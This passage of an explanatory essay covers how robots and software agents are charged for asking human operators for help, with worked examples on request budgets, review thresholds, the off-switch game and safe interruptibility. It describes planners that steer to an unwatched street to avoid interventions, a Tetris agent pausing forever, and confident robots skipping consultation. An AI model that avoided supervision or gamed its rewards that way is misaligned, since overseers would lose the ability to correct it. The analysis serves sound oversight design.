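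A simpler rule, which requested help whenever the estimated chance of success was low, completed only 42.5 per cent of the tasks, with 1.0 request per task. A little help raised the estimate, so the small model took over again and soon got stuck. The charge worked better because its calculation included the further requests that each request would lead to.

### When future needs are uncertain

A robot rarely knows at the start of a shift which questions will come up. Suppose each of the five occasions is equally likely to be worth 4.0, 2.5, 1.2, 0.6 or 0.2. With a charge between 1.2 and 2.5, the robot still makes two requests per shift on average, but it makes exactly two in only 35 per cent of shifts and more than two in 32 per cent. If the operator can't answer a third question, the charge won't prevent the robot from asking it.

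To stay within the cap on every shift, the robot needs a price that changes. Before each request, it should compare the answer's value with what it could expect to gain by saving the request for later:

| Occasions left, including this one | Price with two requests left | Price with one request left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.00 | – |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

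A robot that asks on the first occasion should use its remaining request on the second only if the answer is worth 4.0. If it still has both requests with two occasions left, it should ask both times, because it gains nothing by saving a request.

With these changing prices, the robot gains 5.45 per shift on average. If it asked for every answer worth at least 2.5 until its requests ran out, it would gain 5.15. With a fixed charge and a cap that applied only to the average, it would gain 6.50. Enforcing the cap on every shift reduces the average gain by about 16 per cent, which a manager could compare with the cost of having someone available for the occasional third question.

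Tang and colleagues warn that a charge may fail to reproduce a cap even on average unless the problem meets certain mathematical conditions, so a designer should check the resulting policy against the budget. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* uses charges in training, then blocks any action that would exceed the remaining budget. For example, it switches off a radio station that has too little energy left. An operator centre could combine a charge with a block in the same way, as long as robots had a safe fallback action when they were blocked from asking for help. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies the charge to the chance of exceeding the budget, with a separate charge for each budget size.

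### A charge for the first call

Sometimes every policy has some chance of leading to a dead end, a state from which the robot can't reach its goal alone. Andrés, De Barros and colleagues (2018), in *When a Robot Reaches Out for Human Help*, add human actions to the planner's model so that at least one policy always reaches the goal. They compare minimising the chance of using human help with minimising the total expected cost, which includes a penalty the first time the robot uses help. They show that the two objectives are equivalent if the penalty is large enough.

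An invented choice of routes shows how large that may be:

| Route | Travel time | Chance of needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 minutes | 5% |
| Middle | 16 minutes | 1% |
| Long | 60 minutes | 0.9% |

If the first call for help counts as 100 minutes, the short route is best, with an expected total of 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15 minutes. The middle route is better above 150 minutes. The long route has the lowest chance of needing help, but it becomes the best choice only when a call counts as more than 44,000 minutes, or about a month. A designer who tells the planner to minimise the chance of needing help is in effect counting a call as at least 44,000 minutes.

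A first-use charge is realistic when most of the cost comes from getting a person involved, such as sending a crew or having an operator study an unfamiliar scene. But it makes every later question free, so a designer may need to add a smaller charge for each minute.

### The cost of oversight per case

In office work, a software agent may handle some steps of a case and pass others to a person. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, give a formula for the expected cost:

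cost per case = cost of an agent's step × all steps + extra cost of a person's step × steps passed to a person

One term in the objective estimates how many steps are passed to a person, based on how often cases enter each situation where the agent must hand over. Another term adds a penalty for every mistake the agent makes alone.

They tested the method on records of purchase orders and invoices at a multinational company. A simulated agent learned the usual next step from the earlier 80 per cent of cases, and they tested it on the other 50,347. The agent handed a step to a person if the situation was rare, if a lot of money was at stake or if past practice varied too much. Relaxing the limit on how much past practice could vary gave these results:

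| Limit on variation | Steps passed to a person, per case | Cases completed without an agent error | Cases completed with no error and no person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3.02 | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 2.26 | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| Loose | 1.90 | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Cases averaged about 5.5 steps. If an agent's step cost 5 cents and a person's cost $2.00 (both invented figures), the strict limit would cost $6.17 per case and the loose one $3.98, before counting mistakes. Based on the reported accuracy, the loose limit would lead to about 0.6 more mistakes per case, so it would be cheaper overall only if each mistake cost less than about $3.60.

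The calculation treats every human step as correct. It also counts the agent's choice as a mistake whenever it differs from the next recorded step, even though that choice might have been acceptable. The agent's real error rate could therefore be lower, which would favour the loose limit.

### The least help that meets a target

*KnowNo*, a method for robots that follow spoken or written instructions, was an early attempt to guarantee a success rate with little human help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one of them metal. A language model lists possible actions and scores each one, and the robot keeps every action whose score reaches a threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and asks a person to choose if there are several.

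The threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The designer collects a few hundred example tasks (Ren and colleagues used 400) and sets the threshold at a score that the correct action reached in the required share of them, with a small allowance for chance. If new tasks resemble the examples and people always answer correctly, the robot will succeed at least as often as required. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot will then ask for help more often. The method needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the alternatives in the study.

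Ren and colleagues define "minimal help" as the shortest average list of options, which isn't the same as the fewest requests. For example, if the lists for three tasks contain one, one and five actions, they average 2.3 and lead to one request, for the list of five. If each list contains two actions, the average falls to 2 but all three tasks lead to requests. A company that pays for each interruption would prefer the first case, despite its longer average.

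*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extended the approach to teams of robots, which can also seek help from one another. With a small language model, the robots requested help at a rate of 8.9 per cent when the success target was 90 per cent, and 15.6 per cent when it was 95 per cent.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply the same kind of objective to software agents. They look for the cheapest rule for human review that meets a reliability target, and test it with 750 audits of patient records. One audit question is whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent gives a verdict and states its confidence, and a person reviews any verdict below a confidence threshold. The reliability of the whole system is:

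reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

Two of the 16 systems tested, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without human review, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent respectively. To meet a target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 per cent, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 audits. Sonnet 5 needed fewer because its confidence was a better guide to which verdicts were wrong.

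No clinician took part in the reviews. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, although the cases an agent is least sure of may also be hard for people. Sonnet 5's rule would still meet the target if reviewers were right 68 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.4's would require 81 per cent.

The review rates also include a safety margin. Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold to reach 81 per cent on half of the cases, then checked on the other half that the evidence supported 76 per cent. Without a margin, fewer than half of the rules passed this check across the range of targets. If cases had been chosen for review at random, people would have had to review nearly half of them for either system to reach 81 per cent, so choosing them by confidence saved some work, even with GPT-5.4.

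Comparisons at a single target can mislead when an agent uses only a few confidence levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could meet its target only if everything was reviewed. Qwen 3.7 Plus was as accurate as MiniMax M3 and had a better confidence signal, but it needed nearly twice as much review because its closest available threshold overshot the target.

A guarantee also obscures the amount of human review it requires, which can rise sharply with the target. At a target of 85 per cent, every system needed review of more than 90 per cent of its cases. Much of that increase follows from the assumption that reviewers are right only 90 per cent of the time, so a 90 per cent target would require the system to match them. A manager who wanted higher reliability would have to make the review more accurate, for example by having two people check each difficult case.

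### Can requests become rare?

A robot that remembers its operator's answers should need fewer of them over time. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) ask whether it can ask less often without risking a catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm. A low average error rate isn't enough, because a robot with a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

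The first proof shows that this is impossible in general. In the worst case, any learning method that asks for help at a rate falling towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the person it could have asked would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where an answer in one region is no help in another, so a method that seldom asks has to guess in most of them.

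Requests can become rare under two main conditions. An action the person considers right in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar situations, and the person's behaviour must belong to a known family of rules simple enough to learn. The robot then follows its best current rule in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. It also asks occasionally at random to correct the rule. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero, and so does the extra risk compared with following the person throughout. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same division between familiar and unfamiliar situations.

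The guarantee may take effect extremely slowly. With T steps and n numbers to describe each situation, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit on the share of steps with a request is:

share of steps with a request ≈ T^(−1/(4n + 2))

The limit falls to 10 per cent after a million steps with one number, but only after 10⁴² steps with ten. This is a worst-case upper limit, and a real robot might need far fewer requests, but a company can't usefully forecast from it how many operators it can do without next year. The proof also assumes that help is available immediately, and it puts no price on a request.

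### Setting the price

A planner that uses a charge needs operator time, delay and attention in one unit. For a one-minute request from the delivery robot, using the earlier invented figures, the costs in dollars might be:

| Cost | Who bears it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The meal arrives later | The customer, and the company if it gives a refund | $0.50 |
| Other robots wait for the operator | Those robots' customers | $3.89 if one operator is busy 70% of the time |
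| A distracted operator gives worse answers later | Whoever relies on those answers | $0.80 |
| The interruption is stressful | The operator | What the operator would pay to avoid it |
| Extra pay | The employer | Nothing on a fixed shift, or $1.00 for someone on call at $60 an hour |

A company that counts only its own spending will leave out much of this list. If a car blocks a road while it waits for an answer, the delay charge should include the time lost by the drivers behind it.

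The rows can also overlap. The earlier $1.00 cost of a request included 50 cents for a minute of the operator's wages. That is a reasonable estimate if the operator would otherwise do other useful work. On a fixed shift, the real cost of the minute is the value of what the operator could have done with it, which is close to nothing if nobody else needs help and $2.50 if five robots are waiting. Adding the 50 cents to the waiting cost counts the same minute twice.

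Other overlaps are easier to miss. The amount an operator would pay to avoid an interruption may already reflect worry about later mistakes. A separate delay penalty may count a wait that the planner's discount factor already penalises. Tang and colleagues recommend fixing the weights before a test or reporting each cost separately in its own unit. Separate reporting is better for stress, which has no obvious dollar value.

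For software agents, the person who answers may not be the only one who spends time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) lists reviewer attention, repeated attempts, testing and rework among the costs that a bill for using the model leaves out. At Google, a developer spends about 60 minutes on average getting their own code change through review, and a charge based only on the reviewer's minutes would leave out that time.

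Companies should count standby cost when deciding how many operators to employ. Suppose one operator gets 42 one-minute requests an hour and is therefore busy 70 per cent of the time. By the earlier queueing formula, robots wait a total of 98 minutes each hour, which costs $49 at 50 cents a minute. A second operator would cost $30 an hour and cut the waiting to about 6 minutes, or $3. That saves $46 in waiting, so the company should hire the second operator. With only 24 requests an hour, all the waiting would cost $8, and a second operator would not be worth $30.

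With the second operator on duty, the delay each request causes other robots costs about 16 cents, down from $3.89. The two operators still cost $60 an hour, or $1.43 for each of the 42 requests. If the planner included that $1.43 in its charge, robots would forgo help worth more than the delay it causes, and the company would save nothing on wages. If the number of requests then halved, the standby cost per request would double to $2.86, and robots would ask for help even less often.

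If a lasting software change would make the whole fleet ask operators for help less often, the manager should compare any wages saved with the value of all the answers the robots would no longer get.

The right penalty also varies during the day as queues grow and shrink, and it depends on what robots or software agents can do while they wait. For example, the pairwise price in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* falls when agents have other work to do.

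### A price that is too low or too high

The charge often doesn't need to be exact. Suppose the delivery robot meets six gaps, one for each of the starting chances of fitting used earlier, from 30 to 99.9 per cent. The operator is right 90 per cent of the time and a request really costs $1.00. The charge in the robot's planner then has these effects:

| Charge in the planner | Requests | Net gain from asking, at the true cost |
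|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | $3.16 |
| $1.00 | 2 | $3.95 |
| $2.50 | 2 | $3.95 |
| $3.00 | 1 | $2.15 |
| $4.00 | 0 | $0 |

Any charge between 96 cents and $2.80 gives the best result. A charge of $3.00 loses more than a charge of zero, so with an idle operator it is safer to set the charge too low than too high.

The opposite is true when the operator is busy. Suppose two requests for every six gaps keep the operator busy 40 per cent of the time, and four requests 80 per cent. The average wait would rise from 40 seconds to 4 minutes. At 50 cents a minute, a charge of $1.00 would produce a net gain of $3.28, but a charge of zero would produce a loss of $4.84, leaving the fleet worse off than if its robots never asked for help.

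If the penalty for asking a person is too low, the person's answers can also get worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves a coding agent's actions and pays less attention as requests pile up. In the model, safety is highest when the agent sends only some of its actions for approval. In an invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them harmful. If it sends the 200 that look riskiest, including 18 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of those 18, about 4 harmful actions get through. If it sends all 1,000 and the tired reviewer catches only 60 per cent of the harmful ones, 8 get through. The model wasn't tested with people, so it doesn't show at what point a real reviewer would start to miss more.

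Companies may find it harder to notice a price that is too high than one that is too low. Operators complain and queues grow when the price is too low, but when it is too high, the records show only few requests and a small bill, not what the missing answers would have been worth. Tang and colleagues describe a similar gap in the data for assistants that offer help. When the assistant stays silent, the data don't show whether the user needed help. A company could check its price when operators are free by having robots ask a small random sample of the questions they would normally skip and recording how often the answers change what the robots do.

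## Should a system be charged for being supervised?

The argument for putting operator attention into a planner's objective has three steps:

- Operator attention is scarce.
- A planner that treats a scarce resource as free overuses it.
- So the planner's objective should include the cost of operator attention.

Operators' attention is scarce when many requests arrive at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut, though less so on a quiet afternoon. A robot with a charge of zero can also overuse that attention. In the example of six gaps, it sent four requests when only two were worth their cost. But scarcity and overuse show only that someone should weigh the cost of attention, and that could be the manager who plans the shifts. The charge belongs in the robot's planner only if the planner responds by giving up the least valuable help.

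The objection to charging a system for supervision is that an optimiser will reduce the charge by any means open to it. The total falls when the robot needs less help, but also when it goes without help it needs or works where people are less likely to check it. The robot doesn't need to want to escape supervision for this to happen, because its planner picks whichever option has the lowest total. A similar concern led Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, to look for learning methods that teach an agent neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They mention a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, as an example of how rewards can produce unintended behaviour.

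### Requests and interventions

The objection applies much more strongly to charging for interventions than to charging for requests. The planner chooses whether to make a request, but it can affect interventions only by changing the conditions that lead to them, including whether anyone is watching.

Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two streets, which are equally long and equally likely to get the meal there on time. On one street an operator watches through cameras and has a 4 per cent chance of stepping in unasked. On the other, nobody sees the robot unless it sends a request. On either street, the robot has a 5 per cent chance of needing to ask for help. The expected charges per trip are:

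| Charge | Watched street | Unwatched street | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Either |
| $1 per request | 5 cents | 5 cents | Either |
| $1 per intervention | 4 cents | 0 | Unwatched |
| $1 for each of them | 9 cents | 5 cents | Unwatched |

A much smaller charge for interventions would break the tie in the same way.

The charge does less harm if the objective already counts the damage that operators prevent. If each intervention prevented a $40 jam, the watched street would be worth 0.04 × $40 = $1.60 more per trip, and a charge of 4 cents wouldn't change the choice. But when operators step in over something the designer forgot to include in the objective, such as a robot that keeps stopping across a wheelchair ramp, the planner assigns both streets the same value, and the charge steers the robot away from supervision.

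Charging only for requests can have the opposite effect. If the operator on the watched street noticed half of the robot's difficulties before it asked for help, the expected charge there would fall to 2.5 cents, and the planner would favor that street. This is the safer of the two errors, but it uses up operators' time.

### The off-switch game

A charge for requests still makes a robot more likely to act alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) provides a simple model for working out how much. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to a person, U, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or switch it off.

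The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, then:

Δ = the smaller of [chance that U > 0 × average gain] and [chance that U < 0 × average loss]

This value, like that of a perfect answer, is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

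Waiting is free in the original game. If consulting the person costs c, the robot should wait only when Δ is greater than c. With the delivery robot's payoffs, a gain of $5 or a loss of $40, waiting pays when the chance that the action is good falls within these ranges:

| Cost of consulting | Person always right | Person right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Above 0% and below 100% | 47% to 98.6% |
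| $1 | 20% to 97.5% | 59% to 95.9% |
| $3 | 60% to 92.5% | 82% to 90.4% |
| $4 | 80% to 90% | Never |
| $4.50 | Never | Never |

The right-hand column assumes that the robot obeys the person even when the person is probably wrong. A person's mistakes narrow the range even without a charge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

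The robot gives up below each range, losing at most a delivery, and acts alone above it. If supervision costs $3, a robot with a perfect supervisor would still act alone when it has a 7 per cent chance of losing $40.

Waiting for a person is also worth less when the robot is more confident about U. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with an average of 1. Waiting for a perfectly reliable person is then worth 0.40 if the standard deviation is 2, 0.08 if it is 1, and 0.004 if it is 0.5. The bell curve keeps the example simple, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

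A robot that isn't charged for supervision loses nothing by waiting for a reliable person, even when it is very confident. Any charge creates a level of confidence above which the robot acts alone, and a robot that learns from experience may well reach it. Acting alone saves the person's time if the confidence is justified, but if the confidence comes from a mistaken objective, the robot stops consulting people when it most needs correction. Making the robot doubt everything would not solve this, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty lowers the value of its work.

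Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds an explicit cost of asking the operator. In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf when its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket that the operator can't see. For an operator who cares about safety, the grasp is worth −840 on this shelf but would be worth +430 on a sound one. The robot assigns a 50 per cent chance to this type of operator and 50 per cent to a type who would never want to stop it. If asking costs 100, the robot should ask when the chance of a safety-minded operator is above 100 / 840, or about 12 per cent, so it should ask here. If asking cost 420, the threshold would be 50 per cent and the robot would no longer ask.

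The robot may not ask even at the lower cost. The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so the grasp looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. An operator who treats requests as routine will approve it. The robot then gains nothing by asking, so it goes ahead without asking and probably topples the stack. But if it is common knowledge that the robot asks only after finding a hazard, the request serves as a warning and the operator stops the grasp. Tong notes that requests can carry this information if they are scarce. This is a reason to charge for requests besides saving operators' time.

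### Safely interruptible agents

Interventions can reduce a robot's reward even if no designer sets a charge for them. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its owner cares more about the boxes outdoors.

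A safely interruptible agent avoids this bias. However people interrupt it during training, it should eventually learn to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy, not as an event in its surroundings. Whether the robot then learns the right lesson depends on how it updates its estimates:

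- **Q-learning** values an action by its reward plus the value of the best action available next. If a person forces a different action, the estimate for the earlier one doesn't suffer.
- **Sarsa** uses the action the robot really takes next, even if a person forced it. It therefore marks down actions that tend to lead to interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible but Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its updates use the action the robot would have chosen itself.

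The proof assumes that the number of states is finite, that the robot can get from any state to any other, and that it keeps trying every action in every state. Constant interruptions could prevent it from trying them all, so the robot has to ignore some interruptions during training. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the robot obeys a stop command at step t with probability 1 − 1/ln(t), which is still only 93 per cent after a million steps. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but it is too low for a robot on a street.

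Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designer has written the correct reward for the task. If the designer attached a penalty to the step before each interruption, Q-learning would treat the penalty as part of the task and learn to avoid it. Safe interruptibility in effect sets the penalty for interventions to zero. The warehouse robot therefore keeps going outside, even though someone has to carry it back half the time, and a person or another program has to decide whether the boxes are worth that effort.

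### Robots that learn from a penalty

Some robots do improve when interventions count against them. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, gave a robot a reward of −1 for the step before each intervention and 0 for every other step, with no reward for the task itself. They compared this with DAgger methods, which train the robot to copy an expert's corrections. The experts in these simulations were programs of varying skill, and the scores below are averages on a scale where 100 is a reference expert's score:

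| Task | Penalty, interventions follow mistakes | Penalty, interventions at random | Best DAgger method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 78 | 35 | 54 |
| Walking on two legs | 104 | 67 | 67 |
| Hopping | 109 | 91 | 51 |

Luo and colleagues describe their method as two to three times better on average, but the ratio from these figures is 1.4 to 2.1. The advantage was largest with weak experts. On the walking task, with an expert that scored about 20, the robot scored 103 with the penalty and 20 with the best DAgger method. The penalty works with weak experts because recognising a mistake is often easier than correcting it.

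A person then supervised a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes of training, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every test attempt. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds.

These results don't refute the objection to penalizing interventions, because the supervisor watched throughout training and the robot couldn't change that. It could reduce interventions only by giving the supervisor less reason to intervene. The delivery robot choosing between two streets could also reduce them by taking the street where it is supervised less, so success in a fully supervised laboratory is weak evidence for putting the same penalty in a deployed planner.

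The later *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller penalty. It spreads about 0.1 points over the three steps before an intervention, for only the first two interventions in each attempt. A successful attempt earned 10 points, so the penalties totalled at most 2 per cent of that reward. On an easy peg task, the robot reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes with the penalty, but only 92 per cent after 30 minutes without it. Copying the person's corrections mattered more, since success was just 20 per cent without it. The researchers tested these changes on only one task.

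*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that RLIF's model of human behaviour was unrealistic. Eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, rather than straight after a bad action. A penalty on the last step before an intervention may therefore penalise the wrong action. When four people trained robots on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed.

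Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method instead gives a bonus for the steps on which a person intervenes. This encourages the robot to explore what the person did, but it could also teach the robot to get into trouble. To prevent this, they keep two estimates of value, so that the bonus doesn't spread back to the actions that led to the intervention. When they used a single estimate, performance fell as the bonus grew. With two estimates, a two-armed robot learned to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50 per cent of attempts. The best alternative method never succeeded and needed 36 takeovers during training, compared with 17 for theirs.

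A robot can learn from interventions without being penalised for them. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) treats learning from imperfect corrections as a constrained problem. Its reward is 10 for finishing the task and −0.05 for every other step, whether or not a person intervenes. By contrast, *UniIntervene* (2026) penalises human interventions during training and uses a learned module to decide when an intervention should begin. That arrangement would need more care outside the laboratory, because the system penalised for interventions would also control when they happen.

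### Where to put the charge

Overall, the arguments favour charging a deployed planner for ordinary requests but not for interventions or for being watched. Penalties for interventions belong in training sessions that someone supervises throughout. Interventions in daily work still have to be counted somewhere, such as in the budget of the designer or fleet scheduler. In the rainy warehouse, the robot would not learn from the interruptions, but the manager could compare the value of the boxes outside with the time spent carrying the robot in, and keep it indoors when the forecast is bad.

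Moving every charge to the scheduler would go too far, because each robot would again treat requests as free. If the scheduler is a program that assigns routes and is charged for interventions, it also has the same incentive as the delivery robot to choose the unwatched street. A person should therefore decide how much supervision each area gets, and the scheduler should treat that amount as fixed.

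A designer can also exempt safety-critical checks from the charge, such as whether a stopped school bus has its signals on. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) formalize this idea by ruling out every policy that could lead to an unsafe action, then choosing the remaining policy with the lowest oversight cost. They prove that such a policy exists whenever safe operation is possible, and that neither the system nor the person can safely lower the cost by changing their behavior unilaterally.

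In their simulation, a program had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The penalty was 50 points for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated supervisor didn't know the way to the goal and could only pick a random safe move. Unsafe steps still fell from about 15 per cent to zero during training, while the program went from asking on about half of all steps to asking on 28 per cent.

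The simulation penalised unsafe steps heavily instead of strictly forbidding them. With the point values it used, and ignoring later steps, a consultation that deducts 0.2 points is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an unsafe step by more than 0.4 percentage points. A strict rule would allow no such risk. Either approach protects only against dangers the designer has listed. The designer must also decide which checks are exempt from the deduction, since a planner that classified its own requests would control its own deductions. Overman and Bayati also tested the idea on office-style software tasks, but language models played both the agent and the supervisor. In their model a supervisor can step in only after a request, so the results don't cover interventions the agent didn't ask for.

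A system should have a fixed minimum of oversight and be charged only for requests beyond it, because there may be dangers that nobody has listed. If an operator looks at each of 43 robots for 30 seconds every hour, at random times that don't depend on where the robot is or what it is doing, the checks take 21.5 minutes, or 36 per cent of the operator's time. At $30 an hour, they cost 25 cents per robot an hour. The planner can't reduce this cost by changing its plan, so the cost doesn't affect which plan it chooses. The robot also gets the same checks on either street, which removes most of the difference in oversight between the two streets.

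Such a minimum gives little protection against individual accidents, because the operator sees less than 1 per cent of each robot's working time. It is much better at finding faults that the whole fleet shares. If a fault is visible in one check in a hundred, and the operator recognises it when it appears, the operator will find it in a little over two hours on average with 43 robots. The minimum should stay in place when requests become rare, since the robots may be working well or failing to detect their mistakes.
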